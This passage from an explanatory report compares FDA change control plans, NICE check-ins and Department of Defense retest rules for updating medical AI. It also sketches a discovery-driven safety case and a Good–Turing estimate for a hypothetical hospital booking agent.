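If an update misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and hold the update back. However, if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the manufacturer may test again. Retesting is reasonable after a real fault, such as a corrupted file, but a manufacturer that always found an outside cause would be giving itself extra chances to pass.

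NICE's check-ins with the makers of fracture software and the retest rules in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 ask for different things:

| | NICE check-ins | Manual 5000.101 | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the commitment | The company | Mainly the programme manager and testers | The manufacturer |
| Main commitment | Collect the agreed evidence, and report significant software changes that could affect it | Write criteria that trigger new tests after fielding | Make only the listed changes, tested by the agreed methods |
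| Pass mark for an update | None | Each programme chooses | The manufacturer proposes, and the FDA reviews |
| If things go wrong | NICE can withdraw its guidance if the evidence is late or unlikely to close the gaps | The programme decides | The manufacturer holds the update back; breaking the plan can lead to seizure or an injunction |

The Department of Defense also requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain a model and which tests must follow. Testers must help detect drift in incoming data early and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. These duties fall mostly on government staff, so they bind a developer only as far as the contract does.

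Of the three, the FDA's plan commits developers to the most, but it might not have stopped version 2. The vendor chooses which hospitals' images to test on, and version 2 might have passed on those. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether users can decline an update and whether there will be a way to undo one, but this does not give hospitals the right to do either. The department therefore still needs its own test and contract terms.

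### Hazards that only testing reveals

A predetermined plan works best for changes that someone can list in advance, and the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific ones. Generative AI fits this approach poorly. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model a device is built on as well as their own model. The FDA's paper is for discussion and sets no requirements.

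For systems whose hazards come to light only when people test them, *A Structured Approach*, published in January 2026, contains a "discovery-driven" pattern for a safety case. It begins with limits on what the system can do, and then adds each hazard as testers find it, with an explanation, a fix and a measurement of the risk that remains. For the X-ray vendor's imagined booking agent, the argument might go like this:

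1. The booking system lets the agent do nothing except propose appointments in one clinic's calendar.
2. Testers found that the agent sometimes chose the wrong one of two patients with the same name. It had searched by surname, so the vendor now makes it use the patient's number.
3. After the fix, the agent made no such mistake in 300 trials, so the true rate is probably below 1%.
4. Testing continues, and any new kind of mistake reopens the plan.

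The second step can go wrong if the testers settle on the first plausible explanation, so someone else should try to reproduce the fault after the fix. The third step covers only the hazard the testers found.

The number of kinds of problem seen exactly once in testing gives a rough estimate of how often new kinds will appear. Suppose 200 test sessions produced at most one problem each and revealed 12 kinds of problem, four of which appeared only once. The chance that the next session reveals a new kind is then about 4 in 200, or 2%. This Good–Turing estimate assumes that the test sessions resemble real use, so it does not apply to attackers. At 20 bookings a day, the clinic could expect to meet a new kind of problem within about three days, so a member of staff should keep approving every appointment.
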